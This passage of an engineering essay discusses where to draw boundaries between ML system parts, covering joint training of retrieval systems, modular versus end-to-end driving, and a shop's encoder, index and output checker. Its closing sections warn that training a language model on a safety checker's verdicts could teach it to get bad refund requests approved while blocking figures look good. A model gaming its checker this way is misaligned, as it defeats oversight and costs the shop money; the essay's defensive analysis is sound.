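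The shared reward also lowered citation recall. On a set of questions that require citations, the jointly trained system scored 48.9, compared with 66.4 for the same base model using retrieved documents without any training. The reward didn't depend on citations, and the training questions didn't need several sources. In the shop, a similar loss would affect the output checker, which has to identify the passage that supports a reply.

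*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports smaller gains. Its system's three trainable parts rewrite the question, select documents and write the answer. Training them jointly raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.2 points over ordinary training on examples. According to Song and colleagues, all three parts share a single language model, so a team could not replace the model in one part without changing the others.

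Joint training is also awkward when one of the parts is a search index. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that engineers have to refresh the index periodically as the retriever changes. Between refreshes, the index doesn't match the encoder, much as it didn't before the shop's mistaken refund. The guide adds that training is unstable unless it starts from a retriever that already works.

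### Improving the whole while keeping the parts

Engineers can also optimize parts for a common goal without merging them. In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) gave each part its own reward model, which learns to predict how much that part's output will help the final result. Engineers can then improve a prompt, a model's weights or a setting by whatever method suits it. After each change, the reward models learn from a little new data from the running system, because an output that was good for the old system may be poor for the new one.

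Wu, Sarthi and colleagues tested this on five systems and report an average improvement of 11.92% over the best alternative. For two of the systems, their own results include a better alternative than the one they used for comparison, and using the best alternative for every system reduces the average improvement to about 10.6%. The gain was largest in a search of biomedical records, where the score rose from 41.40 to 50.54. One rival method greatly improved question answering but lowered the accuracy of product recommendations from the unmodified system's 21.21% to 18.18%.

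The reward models picked the output that was better for the whole system 78% of the time. A general language model making the same judgement was right only half the time, no better than chance. A team can therefore get useful information about the whole system without controlling the other parts, but it has to learn from runs of that system.

Optimas changes one part at a time and keeps a change only if the whole system improves. It would therefore have missed the shop's combined update, which helped only when both new parts went in together. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method reaches a point where no single change helps, but they acknowledge that the resulting system may not be the best possible one.

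### Modular and end-to-end driving

Self-driving cars are a hard test of these choices. A modular car has separate perception software, which finds vehicles, pedestrians and lanes, and planning software, which chooses a path. A purely end-to-end car uses one neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering commands.

A perception module limits the information that reaches the planner. If it labels a police officer as a pedestrian, the planner may not receive the information that she is waving traffic through. An end-to-end network can use anything in the picture. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that EMMA, a driving model built on a large language model, handled complex situations much better than a traditional modular approach. But such models can be slow to respond, misjudge where objects are, and overlook objects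 or detect ones that aren't there.

Performance also depends on the available data. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) finds that end-to-end models keep improving with more data in simulation, but the cost of collecting data and the differences between simulation and real roads limit these gains in practice. Modular systems can do well in predictable surroundings without laborious retraining.

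Modular self-driving cars are easier to diagnose than purely end-to-end ones. After a collision with a cyclist, investigators can check whether the perception module's list of detected objects included the cyclist, and so decide whether to start with perception or planning. A purely end-to-end network produces no such list. The list greatly narrows the search, though it doesn't settle which part to repair, as the experiments with the caption writer showed.

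Modularity also lets engineers build a safety case from evidence about each module. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that the current version of this method will reach its limits in fully autonomous cars, because it doesn't account well for circular reasoning. Contracts have a similar problem when two parts' guarantees depend on each other. The paper argues for combining modular design with learning across the whole system, while keeping interfaces that people can interpret.

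Waymo trains the model for its driverless taxis without a boundary between components, but keeps a readable one for driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that training signals pass through the entire model, as in an end-to-end system. The components exchange learned vectors, but the model also produces structured descriptions of objects and roads.

Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and that a car on the road can't "hit refresh". Waymo (2026) also warns that failures of purely end-to-end systems are hard to understand. Waymo is criticising its competitors' designs, so its view isn't independent. Its 200 million driverless miles are good evidence that its approach can work, but they don't show how a purely end-to-end car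 would have done on the same roads.

The combined design could still contain hidden coupling. If the planner relies mostly on the learned vectors, the list of objects might be correct while the car reacts to something else. Engineers can test this in simulation by deleting a pedestrian from the list and leaving the vectors unchanged. If the planned path stays the same, the list does not reliably explain the car's decision.

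### Choosing what to do with a boundary

A team can decide what to do with a boundary by answering four questions:

1. How often do the parts change together? For each part, count last year's releases and work out what share of them forced a change in the other part. Use the higher of the two shares.
2. What would an undetected mismatch cost? Multiply the expected number of mismatches a year by the days until someone notices and the damage per day.
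3. Can a program check the assumption before any harm is done?
4. Is one part a safeguard against the other's mistakes?

The first three answers lead to a starting point:

| | Mismatch is cheap | Mismatch is costly, but a program can check | Mismatch is costly and no program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rarely change together | Keep the boundary | Keep it and add the check | Keep it and share more information |
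| Parts usually change together | Keep it and release the parts together | Move it | Move it, or merge the parts if no better boundary exists |

A check prevents damage, but two teams still have to change their parts every time, so the table recommends moving a boundary even where a check is possible. As a rule of thumb, "rarely" could mean less than a tenth of releases and "usually" more than half. In between, the team should compare the effort of coordinating with the effort of reorganising.

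The team should not merge a safeguard with the part it checks or let that part control the safeguard. Shared control between other parts is justified mainly when waiting for a person would do more harm than a wrong automatic response, as with a circuit breaker. Even then, engineers should limit how much the link can change and check for loops.

The history of changes can mislead, since two parts may have changed separately only because their teams never attempted an improvement that required changing both. A swap test can reveal this if the teams have new versions to try.

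### Moving the boundary between the encoder and the index

Suppose the encoder team released six versions last year, and each required the index team to recompute all its vectors. The index team updated help pages 50 times without requiring a new encoder. The figure to use is the share of encoder releases that affected both parts, which is 100%. The share across all 56 releases is only 11% because it includes the help page updates.

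A mismatch that lasted nine days and caused 30 mistaken refunds a day at $40 each would also cost the shop $10,800. The version check in the retriever's contract would prevent these refunds, but it would also stop automatic answers after every encoder release until the index team had updated the index to match.

According to the table, the boundary should therefore move. The index team now turns passages into vectors, so both teams depend on how the encoder arranges meanings. The encoder team should take over that job, and the index team should supply plain text. This would fit Parnas's rule, because a single module would hide the decision that is likely to change. The encoder team could then prepare a new encoder and a matching set of vectors, and switch both on at once.

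The encoder team's releases will take longer, and the shop will need space for two sets of vectors during each switch. The version check should stay, because a switch can fail halfway.

### Keeping the boundary around the output checker

The language-model team might want to open its boundary with the output checker, because blocked replies annoy customers. It may be tempted to train the model on the checker's verdicts, rewarding it for each reply or request that passes.

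Suppose only one of the language model's 12 releases last year (about 8%) forced a change in the checker. A mistake that gets past both the model and the checker is serious, but the shop can test the checker with planted bad requests. By the table alone, the shop should keep the boundary and run that test on every release. The checker is also a safeguard, which rules out merging it with the model or training the model to satisfy it.

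Suppose the language model would make 1,000 bad requests in a year, of which the checker blocks 990. Suppose also that training the model on the checker's verdicts cuts those 990 requests to 99 but removes none of the ten that the checker misses. The number of blocked requests falls by 90%, but the shop still pays ten bad refunds. The checker's miss rate rises from 1% to about 9% (ten of 109). If the model also learns new ways to get bad requests approved, the shop will lose more money while the blocking figures continue to look good.

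The shop can still share some information. The language model should give the checker a citation for the passage it relied on, and the checker should verify the citation instead of assuming it is correct. The language-model team can read a sample of blocked replies and correct the underlying problems, as long as it measures the results with planted requests kept out of training.

If more of the language model's releases start to require changes to the checker, the checker probably relies on how the model words its replies. The shop should then keep the two separate and have the checker use evidence that the model doesn't write, such as the order date.
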